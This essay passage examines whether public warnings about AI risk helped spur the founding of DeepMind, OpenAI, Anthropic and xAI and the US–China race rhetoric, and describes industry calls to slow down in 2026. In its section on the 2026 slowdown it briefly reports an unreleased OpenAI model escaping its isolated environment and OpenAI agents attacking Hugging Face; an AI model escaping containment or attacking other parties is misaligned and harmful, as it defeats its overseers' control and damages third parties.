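Yudkowsky later said he hadn't believed the argument, but had been shocked that someone who thought he had found a harmful idea would immediately post it in public. His objection was reasonable, but the ban looked like an endorsement of the argument. Few people take the argument seriously, partly because a superintelligence that already exists would seem to gain nothing by punishing people for the past. A short rebuttal would probably have spread the idea less than the ban did, and been kinder to readers who found it upsetting.

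These cases may make suppression look less effective than it is, because nobody writes about the ideas that stayed hidden. They still suggest that it's much easier not to publish something than to remove it after people have noticed. A moderator who has to delete a post should do it quietly, without a public argument about how dangerous it is.

### Deciding whether to give a warning

An unusually wide range of people can misuse an idea once it is pointed out. A terrorist group may have some skill but no promising plan, while a company or government may have the money to act on an exciting idea immediately. The facts are often public already, so whether these people would have noticed them matters more than whether they could have found them. Bostrom suggests judging this by how much "buzz" an idea already has. Few governments or large companies can still be unaware in 2026 that AI might become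 very powerful, so repeating this adds much less risk than it did in 2010. Pointing out a specific attack method that nobody is discussing could still add a lot of risk.

A warning may hold public interest for only a few weeks, but it can inspire a weapons programme or company that lasts for years. The warning's text can also influence AI systems for as long as developers keep training on it.

The unilateralist's curse applies to warnings because any one person can issue one and it can't be taken back. It is better to report a specific way to cause mass harm first to the officials or specialists who could defend against it, and to warn the public only if the defence needs public support. Asking a committee's permission to write about the general risks of AI would be excessive, since the subject is already widely discussed. A writer can instead show a draft to a few people who are new to the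 subject and ask what they think should happen next. The draft needs more work if several of them want their own country to build AI first.

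## What the founding of the AGI laboratories shows about risk warnings

Karnofsky had seen people hear a warning about AI and then hurry to build it, but he wouldn't name them. Critics of the AI safety movement have named people, including founders and early funders of the leading AI companies. They say warnings persuaded capable and wealthy people that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, was possible and important. Some of those people then started or funded companies to build it. If the critics are right, these companies are by far the most important example of an attention hazard in AI.

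### Who makes the charge

The best-known version comes from OpenAI's Sam Altman, who wrote on Twitter on 3 February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and being "critical in the decision to start openai".

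Altman ought to know why he started OpenAI, but he was recalling events from more than seven years earlier, during a public quarrel. Yudkowsky had been blaming Altman and his peers for humanity's likely extinction, and Altman was replying, in effect, that Yudkowsky shared the blame. Altman also joked about a Nobel Peace Prize, a compliment Yudkowsky presumably disliked, since he thinks OpenAI's launch badly damaged humanity's chances of survival.

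In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, Émile Torres makes the fullest case that people who fear AGI have done more to speed it up than people who openly want to go faster. The people who fear AGI popularised the idea in blog posts and at conferences, gave the companies early funding, and in some cases founded them. Torres thinks they did this because they expected somebody to build AGI eventually and thought they were the best people to do it. Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies ideas about human extinction, is a committed critic of these movements and wants governments to stop listening to them. Torres infers much of the argument from who knew whom and what happened next.

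Some journalists who take the fears seriously have reached a similar view. Gregory's *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence* introduces a podcast episode about how the people most worried about AI became the ones racing to build it.

### Idea, motive and justification

A warning could help start a company by giving its founder the *idea*, if the founder hadn't previously thought AGI possible or worth attempting. It could give a *motive* to someone who already had the idea, most obviously through Karnofsky's competition frame, the worry about who builds AGI first. Or it could give a public *justification* to someone who wanted to build AGI anyway, out of curiosity or for money or fame.

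Critics tend not to distinguish between warnings that gave founders the idea, warnings that motivated them, and warnings they used as a justification, but each claim needs different evidence. Showing that a warning gave someone the idea requires knowing what that person believed beforehand. The best evidence of motive is what founders wrote privately while they were deciding. A warning served as a justification if founders cited it publicly but gave different reasons in private. It would not then be the reason they founded the company, though it could still help the company recruit staff.

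The people who gave early warnings about AGI also ran conferences and knew rich investors, so they could introduce founders to investors. Both founders and investors could use these contacts without believing any of the warnings.

The evidence comes in four types, and none of it is disinterested.

| Type of evidence | Main example | Its strength | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document of the time | The founders' emails of 2015 and 2016 | Nobody had yet seen how things would turn out | The writers were often trying to persuade each other |
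| Sworn testimony | Musk's evidence in April 2026 | Lying is a crime, and the other side can cross-examine | The witness wants to win, and is recalling events from a decade ago |
| Later recollection | Altman's post about Yudkowsky | The speaker was there | Hindsight and self-image |
| Critic's inference | Torres's account | It connects facts that the founders may prefer to leave apart | One event following another doesn't prove cause |

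### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. The company had close links to Yudkowsky's circle, but those contacts seem to have mattered more to its founding than the circle's warnings about AI risk.

Hassabis had wanted to work on AI for years. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, reports that in 1997 Hassabis told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human Go player. A friend from Cambridge, who had taught him Go, recalled that at 20 Hassabis already had a plan for what he must do before going into AI. He then ran a video game studio and took a doctorate in neuroscience. In a conversation at Stanford reported by McDowell (2026), Hassabis said the business plan he pitched to investors in 2010 was, in short, to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. These are later recollections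 by Hassabis and an admirer, and a lifelong mission makes a founder look better. Still, his career fits the story, and in the pitch as he remembers it, he promised an enormous prize and didn't mention danger.

Legg is more likely to have been influenced by Yudkowsky. He contributed to SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky created in 2001, and was later active on LessWrong. In a 2011 comment there, which Torres quotes, he called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century". He probably meant it, since he had little to gain by exaggerating the danger of what his own company was trying to build. But he wrote the comment a year after co-founding DeepMind, and it doesn't show that he co-founded the company out of fear. SL4's description of itself also included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", the hypothetical point at which an AI system begins to redesign itself and rapidly becomes superintelligent,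 so Legg could have found as much enthusiasm there as fear.

The Singularity Summit was a similar mixture. Yudkowsky founded this annual conference in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, and Hassabis and Legg spoke there in August 2010. According to Hodson, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and his talk was an "alibi" because he really needed a minute with Thiel. Hodson relied mostly on anonymous sources, and Hassabis declined to be interviewed.

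Sebastian Mallaby had much better access for *The Infinity Machine*, his 2026 book about Hassabis. The two talked for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, so much of the book is Hassabis's own recollection. In Mallaby's account, as retold in the Millicosm blog's *Book Review*, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also reports that Yudkowsky had a part in the introduction. Altman's post seems to have been right on this point.

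Thiel contributed £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised, by Hodson's figures. (Torres gives Thiel's share as $1.85 million, which was worth somewhat less at the time.) But he doesn't appear to have been acting on a warning. In a talk at the 2009 Summit, Thiel said his biggest fear was not a robot uprising but that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. He said this publicly a year before he invested, which makes it better evidence of his motives than a later explanation would be. He also had an ordinary financial interest. When Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014, Thiel and the other early investors made a 5,000 per cent return.

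The charge fits Jaan Tallinn better. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in DeepMind in 2011 and has called AGI by far the biggest risk of this century. Torres writes that Yudkowsky's blog posts convinced Tallinn of the danger, but does not quote Tallinn on why he invested. A worried investor might want some influence over a dangerous project, or might expect it to do well.

Worries about safety may have influenced how Hassabis wanted to build AGI more than whether he built it. The LessWrong post *Book review* quotes Mallaby describing Hassabis as "never part of the Singularity crowd". But Hassabis shared its assumption that a single project with no rivals had the best chance of making AGI safe, and he imagined a group of elite scientists working on it in seclusion. One of Hodson's anonymous sources said that before the sale, DeepMind and Google signed an agreement that put any future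 AGI under the control of an ethics board.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote at the time

Elon Musk, another early investor in DeepMind, tried to buy the company in early 2014 but lost to Google. He may have caused this himself, since both reviews of Mallaby's book report that he had boasted about his stake to Larry Page, Google's co-founder.

That summer Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book arguing that people might be unable to control an AI system much cleverer than they are. Musk soon recommended it on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Those posts are good evidence that the book impressed him, but the book can't have introduced him to AGI, because he had already invested in one AGI company and tried to buy it. Mallaby writes that the bid was "allegedly to safeguard it for humanity". If so, Musk's fear was also older than the book, though he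 could have met similar arguments elsewhere. Bostrom also warned that rival projects might neglect safety to stay ahead, so a careful reader is unlikely to have taken the book as plain encouragement to start another project.

In an early 2015 blog post, Altman praised *Superintelligence* and called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". A decade later he told Bloomberg, in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), that people had been afraid to talk to him in 2014 because he was saying he wanted to start an AGI effort, which was then far outside the mainstream. The story flatters Altman, because other people's fear makes him seem bolder. But if he has the date right, he wanted to build AGI before he warned the public about it.

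The best evidence of motive is the founders' correspondence, which came out through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects it. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If so, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he then ran. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and staff would be paid like those at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from the court file.

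In a few lines, Altman goes from asking whether to stop AI to proposing a race against Google, which is a very clear example of the competition frame. But he was also asking Musk for help. Musk was rich and his fears about AI were well known, so Altman had a reason to mention them whether or not he shared them.

A month later Altman proposed that the laboratory's mission be to create "the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, which he thought was the safest kind of future. Safety would be a "first-class requirement". In the same email he advised waiting to release a letter about regulation until the laboratory was under way. He could then present the letter as his thinking about what constraints the world needed "now that we are doing this". One could read this as using a warning to make the laboratory look responsible, though Altman gave a more innocent reason, that more people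 might support the letter once it was out.

OpenAI's founders didn't try to frighten the public into supporting them. In December 2015 Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the opening paragraphs of its announcement. In the drafts they promised to benefit humanity without having to make a profit and to keep AI out of the hands of a few, but they didn't mention extinction. Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent, and the founders evidently expected idealism to attract more of it than fear would.

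OpenAI's founders understood the arguments about danger. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted wrote to Musk that giving AI away might increase the risk, and linked to a blog post explaining why. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research chief, answered that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, at least for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". When a fact checker from *Wired* asked in March whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted an answer that admitted it might not always be best to share dangerous technology immediately, but didn't mention recruitment. The difference between the private and public reasons was fairly small.

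In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating what he called a "deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years. Three days later, in an email to colleagues approving higher pay offers, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that the result would be very bad if it won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He had no audience to impress, so the email is strong evidence that he was really afraid. He seems to have feared who would control AGI at least as much as AGI itself.

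His clearest statement is slightly weaker evidence, because he was answering a question from the *New York Times* and so knew that the public might read it. In April 2016 he wrote that the wise course was to approach AI with caution and make sure that no one company or person controlled it, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI."

Musk's resentment may also have played a part. Mallaby writes that Musk was still bitter about his failed bid. Hassabis had invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman to a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, held at SpaceX. According to Mallaby, Hassabis felt that they had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used them to "double-cross him" by backing OpenAI. Hassabis is not a neutral source on the founding of a rival, but nothing in the emails rules out resentment as a motive. Musk could have sincerely feared that someone else would control AGI and also resented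 losing the chance to control it himself.

### What they said in court

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, alleging that they had abandoned the nonprofit's charitable purpose. A federal court in California dismissed his claims on 18 May 2026 because he had filed them too late, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026), so it didn't decide whose account of the founding was true. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

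Musk had given his account under oath on 28 April. Gold, Delouya and Maruf report in *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* that he told the jury AI could make everyone prosperous but "could also kill us all". He said that Page had helped to inspire OpenAI by not caring enough about safety, and had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. He had therefore wanted an open-source nonprofit, not a closed, for-profit company, as a "counterpoint" to Google. He also testified, according to the Associated Press, that Google at the time had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent".

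Musk had a great deal to gain from this version of events. He was asking the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $134 billion and to remove Altman, according to *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI over nonprofit claims* (Lyn, 2026). His case depended on OpenAI having begun as a charity. He said the money should go to OpenAI's charitable arm and not to him, but he owned a competitor that would have benefited from OpenAI's defeat.

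The older emails support part of what Musk said. Altman's first proposal was about beating Google, and in a later email, published by OpenAI and quoted by Metz (2024), Musk described the chance of being "a counterweight to Google" as small but not zero, so he can't have invented the fear of Google for the trial. The emails give less support to his claim that he insisted on a charity. In its defense, OpenAI has published a November 2015 email in which he suggested that an ordinary company "with a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better.

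The two sides described similar aims. Brockman, also under oath, said his first goal had always been OpenAI's mission, and that the technology concerned "humanity as a whole". He had a financial interest too, with a stake in OpenAI worth about $30 billion. Altman and Musk have both said they wanted to develop AGI safely and keep it out of any one person's control, and each accuses the other of wanting that control. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the court that Musk occasionally yelled at people for not moving fast enough. Savitt was making an argument, not testifying, but his claim is consistent with the emails, since someone terrified that a rival will win has good reason to demand speed.

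Musk continued to warn people while he funded the work. Gregory reports that in 2017 he urged a meeting of US governors to regulate AI. Less than a week earlier, Sutskever had sent him an email about OpenAI's plans that included the line "Lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage." Gregory finds the email shocking. It shows that Musk's fear did not stop him from funding a company that meant to get ahead. It doesn't prove that his warning was insincere, because someone who feels forced to race might well want a law that slowed everyone down.

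There is much better evidence that risk warnings gave OpenAI's founders a motive for building AGI than that warnings gave them the idea. The main evidence that warnings first interested them in AGI is Altman's later tribute to Yudkowsky. The emails show that the founders feared Google would build AGI first. The warnings had made that fear much more serious, because it would matter less who built AGI first if AGI were just another product.

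### Anthropic

Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They had already worked at an AGI laboratory, so they didn't need a warning to give them the idea of building AGI. Amodei has said in later interviews that he and his colleagues believed larger models would keep becoming more capable, and that safety had to be part of the work from the start. He thought it more productive to leave and pursue their own vision than to keep arguing with someone else's.

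That is the recollection of a chief executive whose company presents itself as unusually careful, and private emails would help to check it. But Amodei's concern about AGI does predate the company. He was working at OpenAI, with no new company to justify, when he gave a 2017 interview to 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists. He said he saw no reason in principle why AGI couldn't destroy humanity, and he thought people should take this seriously, at the very least as a small chance of a very bad outcome.

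The charge is strongest when applied to Anthropic's funding, because people who had taken the warnings seriously were paying for a laboratory that competed with the others. Tallinn provided $25 million and led the company's first large funding round, worth $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who has given heavily to effective altruist causes, also invested. Torres quotes a *New York Times* article that found many early employees were effective altruists and much of the start-up funding came from rich technology executives connected with the movement.

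Torres asks why people who think the race could kill everyone would take part in it, and treats their participation as close to hypocrisy. That seems too quick, because someone who believes that AGI is coming regardless may sincerely prefer a careful company to be among those building it. Torres recognises that many of them reason this way. But Altman reasoned the same way in his first email to Musk. People with doubts about the existing laboratories added another one when they founded OpenAI, and again when they founded Anthropic. Altman didn't want Google to build AGI first, and Anthropic's founders wanted a laboratory that followed their own ideas about safety instead of OpenAI's.

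### xAI

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Four months later he announced his own AI company, xAI. He had by then been investing in AGI for more than a decade, so the idea did not come from a recent warning.

Musk's public reason was partly about safety. In a television interview that April, he said he wanted to build an AI system that sought the truth and tried to understand the universe. He thought such a system would be unlikely to wipe people out because it would find them interesting. He also complained that OpenAI was training its models to be politically correct. Musk said these things at the time, not in hindsight, but he was launching a competitor and had good reason to say that the existing companies were building AI the wrong way. His statements are therefore better evidence of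 how he justified xAI than of why he started it.

Others have been sceptical. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's lawsuit was an attempt to damage a rival, though they had an interest in saying so. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who had no stake in either company, remarked to the lawyers while the jury was out of the room that Musk was creating a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described.

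One of Musk's reasons in the emails of 2015 and 2016 is harder to apply to xAI. He had said that no one company or person should control AI, and had wanted a nonprofit to balance Google, but in February 2026 xAI merged with SpaceX to form a company valued at $1.25 trillion. The emails can't show what he privately thought in 2023. Fear that AI will kill people may still motivate him, and so may dislike of OpenAI or the wish to own a successful AI company.

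## Whether the race would have come without the warnings

Some founders of AGI laboratories were afraid of AI, or of who would control it. But it is unclear how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of them, since their researchers could have done similar work elsewhere. There are three main answers to this question.

### Three answers

Torres and other critics argue that the warnings brought the race forward. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that campaigns for accountability in automated systems, describe one way this could happen. They object that optimists and pessimists both treat AGI as inevitable and so let a guess about the future limit every other decision. Someone who accepts that AGI is coming anyway has little left to ask except who should build it. Altman reasoned this way in his first email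 to Musk.

Others think the warnings hardly mattered, because AI was becoming useful and profitable regardless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. Evidently, many people wanted to build AGI for reasons other than fear. The number of projects is poor evidence of how fast AI would have advanced without the warnings, though, because a few well-funded laboratories have done most of the work that led to today's systems.

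Karnofsky gives the third answer, that the warnings may have sped up AI but were worth it. He acknowledged in Cold Takes that one could argue they had done more harm than good by increasing investment in AI, but he disagreed. He pictured a world without them that might have more time before dangerous AI arrived, but would have "close to zero awareness of - or community around - major risks" from advanced AI. He wrote that "on balance this seems worse".

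He could be right even if the warnings took away a lot of time for work on the danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 people would have worked on it for 20 years without the warnings, and that 1,000 people worked on it for 18 years with them. The warnings would have shortened the time by two years but raised the total work from 1,000 person-years to 18,000. Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to alignment research, according to Müller and Spielkamp, who think such work draws attention away from present harms.

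But Karnofsky's argument has the same difficulty as the critics' argument. If others would have built AGI anyway, others would probably have noticed the danger anyway. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, began warning the public in 2023, after seeing what the new chatbots could do. Without the early warnings, concern would probably have grown later, so they should be credited only with the head start. The head start is also less valuable if early research turns out to be of little use, as much of MIRI's did. Karnofsky's judgement still seems plausible, but he made it in a short footnote about what might have happened, and he gave no estimate of how much time was lost because of the warnings.

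### Which causes depended on the warnings

The technical progress behind the race came mostly from people the warnings hadn't influenced. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in an image-recognition contest. Its error rate was about 15 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. They had trained it on two graphics chips made for video games. The result persuaded large technology companies that deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) worked, and they began hiring its specialists. Researchers at Google, who were trying to improve machine translation, published the transformer in 2017.

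Those two results made cheaper computing much more valuable. Rendall and colleagues point out that developers have been able to turn more data and computing power into steadily better performance for at least a decade. A company with a lot of money and chips therefore had a fairly clear way to improve its models, even if it had never heard of AI risk.

ChatGPT is a harder case, because OpenAI's founders had taken the warnings seriously. Google had announced a similar chatbot, LaMDA, 18 months before ChatGPT came out, but had let only small groups of outsiders try it. This suggests OpenAI didn't bring the underlying technology forward by much. But it probably made the commercial race start sooner, since Google had been in no hurry to release a product that might embarrass it or compete with its search engine.

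Once ChatGPT had shown that people wanted it, companies had ordinary commercial reasons to invest. According to CFG's *Beyond the AI hype*, an explainer from a European think tank, the big technology firms saw AI as a good fit with their cloud computing businesses, and suppliers reported more demand than they could meet. It also quotes an OpenAI employee's claim that the price of using AI models fell by 99 per cent in 18 months. OpenAI sells these models, so the figure deserves some caution, but even a much smaller fall would attract many customers who had never worried about extinction.

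| Cause of the race | Who was responsible | Had the warnings influenced them? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | Chip makers, who at first sold graphics chips mainly for video games | No |
| Deep-learning results of 2012 | Three researchers in Toronto | Apparently not |
| The transformer | Researchers at Google | Apparently not |
| Commercial demand after ChatGPT | OpenAI, then its customers and competitors | OpenAI's founders, yes; most customers, no |
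| Rivalry between states | Governments, military suppliers and AI companies | Some American officials, mainly from 2021 |

The warnings therefore can't explain why powerful AI became possible, but they could have affected, mainly through OpenAI, how soon companies pursued it.

### How to estimate the effect

A rough estimate for one laboratory needs two numbers:

months brought forward = (probability that the laboratory's founding depended on the warnings) × (months by which the laboratory sped up progress)

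Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a laboratory would not have existed without the warnings, and that it brought AGI forward by 12 months. These numbers are invented. The expected effect of the warnings is then

0.5 × 12 months = 6 months

This is an average of two possibilities, one in which the warnings brought AGI forward by a year and one in which they made no difference.

The second number is easy to exaggerate. It is the extra time everyone else would have needed without the laboratory, not the time the laboratory spent on its discoveries. For example, Sutskever left Google to join OpenAI. If OpenAI hadn't existed, he might have done similar work at Google, with more computing power. The laboratory gets credit only for what its people achieved beyond what they and others would have achieved elsewhere.

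Christiano and his critic estimated part of this number when they argued about ChatGPT, and their figures ranged from 1 to 16 weeks. With the same invented 50 per cent, the warnings would account for between half a week and 8 weeks. Those figures leave out OpenAI's earlier work on larger language models, which may have mattered more because it showed competitors what to spend their money on.

Adding up separate estimates for each laboratory usually gives too high a total. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that either of two laboratories alone would bring AGI forward by 12 months, but both together would bring it forward by only 14 because they make mostly the same discoveries. Adding their effects gives 24 months, which is 10 too many. The problem is worse when founders react to one another. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so if OpenAI had never existed, Anthropic probably wouldn't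 have either. An estimate of OpenAI's full effect therefore already includes Anthropic's, and adding Anthropic's separately would count it twice.

It's also possible to underestimate the effect of the warnings. Removing one of the two laboratories while leaving the other in place would delay AGI by only 2 months. Adding the delays for each laboratory gives 4 months, but removing both would delay AGI by 14. It's better to imagine a single world without any of the warnings and estimate when AGI would arrive there. The estimate should also subtract any delay the warnings have caused, for example by persuading a company to pause.

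Nobody can estimate precisely how much the warnings sped up the race. But Google had the transformer, the chips, the money and a working chatbot, so the warnings seem much more likely to have brought the race forward by several months, or perhaps a few years, than by decades. They could have had almost no effect only if OpenAI was almost entirely replaceable, which is hard to believe given how abruptly its competitors changed their plans after ChatGPT.

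### Governments and the language of racing

There is some evidence that Karnofsky's fear about officials came true in Washington, but governments were already competing over AI for other reasons.

Ordinary economic and military rivalry is enough to explain governments' interest in AI. In 2017 China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that whichever nation led in AI would rule the world. By April 2019 more than a dozen governments had announced national AI programmes, according to *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay from the Washington think tank CNAS.

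Some researchers were already worried about the language of racing. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) assessed the risks of talking about a race separately from the risks of an actual one. The risks they considered included developers cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict between states. They accepted that the language partly reflected real events, such as China's new goals and companies' competition for scarce researchers. They also looked for ways of describing AI development that would encourage cooperation instead. Their concern differs slightly from Karnofsky's, because a politician can talk about a race without mentioning that AI might be dangerous.

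*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, describes Mark Zuckerberg telling the Senate in 2018 that restricting American innovation would let Chinese companies get ahead. Military suppliers such as Palantir and Scale AI used the Chinese threat to argue for more defence spending on AI. Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch.

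The influence of concern about AI risk is easier to see from 2021 onward. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how an early concern with preventing misuse of advanced AI became a concern that China would misuse it or reach AGI first. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. Transformer, citing *WIRED*, traces the policy to several officials, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. After ChatGPT's release, senior officials increasingly believed that AGI could come soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain lasting dominance, a possibility Bostrom had discussed at length in *Superintelligence*.

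This is the closest public match to Karnofsky's story about the friend who accepts half the argument. The reporting is fairly credible on this point because Transformer had a reason to play down the connection. Its main funder, Open Philanthropy, had also funded some of the think tanks that the article names as influences on the policy.

It's much less clear that the policy sped up AI. Restricting chips slows the country that can't buy them, and officials who feared AGI may have wanted that. The Trump administration then dropped much of the belief in AGI but kept racing. Sriram Krishnan, one of its AI advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", but the administration's 2025 plan aimed at global dominance in AI. If officials who reject the warnings race as eagerly as those who accept them, the warnings probably weren't the main reason for racing.

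China may not be racing toward AGI at all. In a 2025 paper, which Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story that China is racing to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use China as a justification. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

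Public documents can't rule out a secret programme, and Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to what China says and does in public. They also warn that American talk of a race could provoke China into joining one. That would be a serious harm, but much of the blame would belong to companies and politicians who used talk of a race for their own purposes.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

If the warnings helped start the race, they might also help slow it. In September 2026 people inside the leading companies began saying publicly that development was moving too fast. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thought no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".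 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to pace its development, and Altman and Musk agreed.

The government's answer clearly used the competition frame. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China got ahead, "nothing else matters". President Trump's response, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Against racing to AGI* (2025) offers a reply to Bessent. It accepts that racing might make sense against an opponent who was certain to race, but argues that nobody can be certain of this, and that a country can influence its opponent's choice through deterrence and cooperation.

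Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the worries "made up", according to *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026). As a seller of chips, he has an obvious interest. Martindale also reports that the Chinese authorities dismissed the worries as fearmongering. This dismissal gives Bessent's prediction some support, though a government can dismiss a warning without racing.

The companies' actions are better evidence than their statements.

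| When | What the company did | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models | An unreleased model had escaped its isolated environment |
| September | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its strongest models | To work on safety |
| November | Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model until at least January | To strengthen safeguards and alignment |

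The August pause, reported in Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), directly followed an incident. The September pause is harder to classify. Yicai, a Chinese business news service, reports in *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) that OpenAI later said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, but by then the attack on Hugging Face was public and the company was under pressure to respond.

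Anthropic's delay is the best candidate for an effect of warnings. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that safety and security concerns led to it. Amodei wrote that it "was not caused by any safety incidents", according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to work on safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei had a reason to reassure investors that nothing had gone wrong, because Anthropic had gone public eleven days before the announcement. The year's incidents may also have made him more cautious, even if no single one caused the delay.

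The timing suggests that the warnings alone weren't enough. Altman had known the arguments since at least 2015. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that in May 2025 he was still asking the Senate for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". He agreed to a slower pace only after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company and its models had become much more capable. Alexandr Wang is a similar case. In January 2025, as head of Scale AI, he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America had to win the "AI War". By late 2026 he was running Meta's AI division and said publicly that people must not hand control of society to AI. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the article, reports that he said this after news that Claude had solved a famous mathematical problem.

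The warnings may still have affected how companies interpreted the incidents. A company that had never heard of AI risk might have treated an escaped agent as a software bug, fixed it and carried on training. Huang and Trump heard about the same incidents and drew a different conclusion. This is weak evidence that the warnings mattered, because Huang had a commercial reason to disagree and neither man had to run the systems involved.

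Some critics think the warnings helped cause the incidents. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do along the way, and he blames this attitude for the Hugging Face attack. His point about motives is fair, but ordinary commercial pressure can also lead staff to ignore an alarm during a test.

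Money could also explain some of the restraint. UA.News quotes the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who thinks a slowdown would suit the laboratories because each new model costs far more than the last. Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent on the day it announced the delay, although a broker also recommended the shares that day. Other critics accuse Anthropic of wanting rules that would protect it from competitors. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out on X that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits while its staff were calling for restraint.

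The delays so far have been short. Anthropic's six weeks are less than a quarter of the hypothetical six-month speed-up, and the world would regain that time only if every other leading company also waited. Smaller research projects at Anthropic continued during the delay. An agreement between companies to slow down may also break competition law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether one would be legal. Amodei wants Congress to make the limits compulsory. If Congress does so partly because of the warnings, the delay could become long enough to change the overall estimate.

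### Evidence that would change each side's mind

The claim that the warnings brought the race forward would be weaker if Google's internal records showed that it had already scheduled a public chatbot for early 2023, because ChatGPT would then have brought the race forward by only a few months. The claim would also be weaker if most of OpenAI's early researchers had firm plans to do the same work elsewhere.

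People who think the warnings hardly mattered should change their minds if the records instead showed that Google intended to keep its chatbot private for years. If private notes from before 2016 showed that several investors funded AGI because they thought somebody careful had to build it first, the warnings would have helped raise money as well as providing a motive. For governments, the best evidence would be the briefings officials read before approving the chip restrictions, or Chinese documents that cite American fears of AGI as a reason to start a programme.

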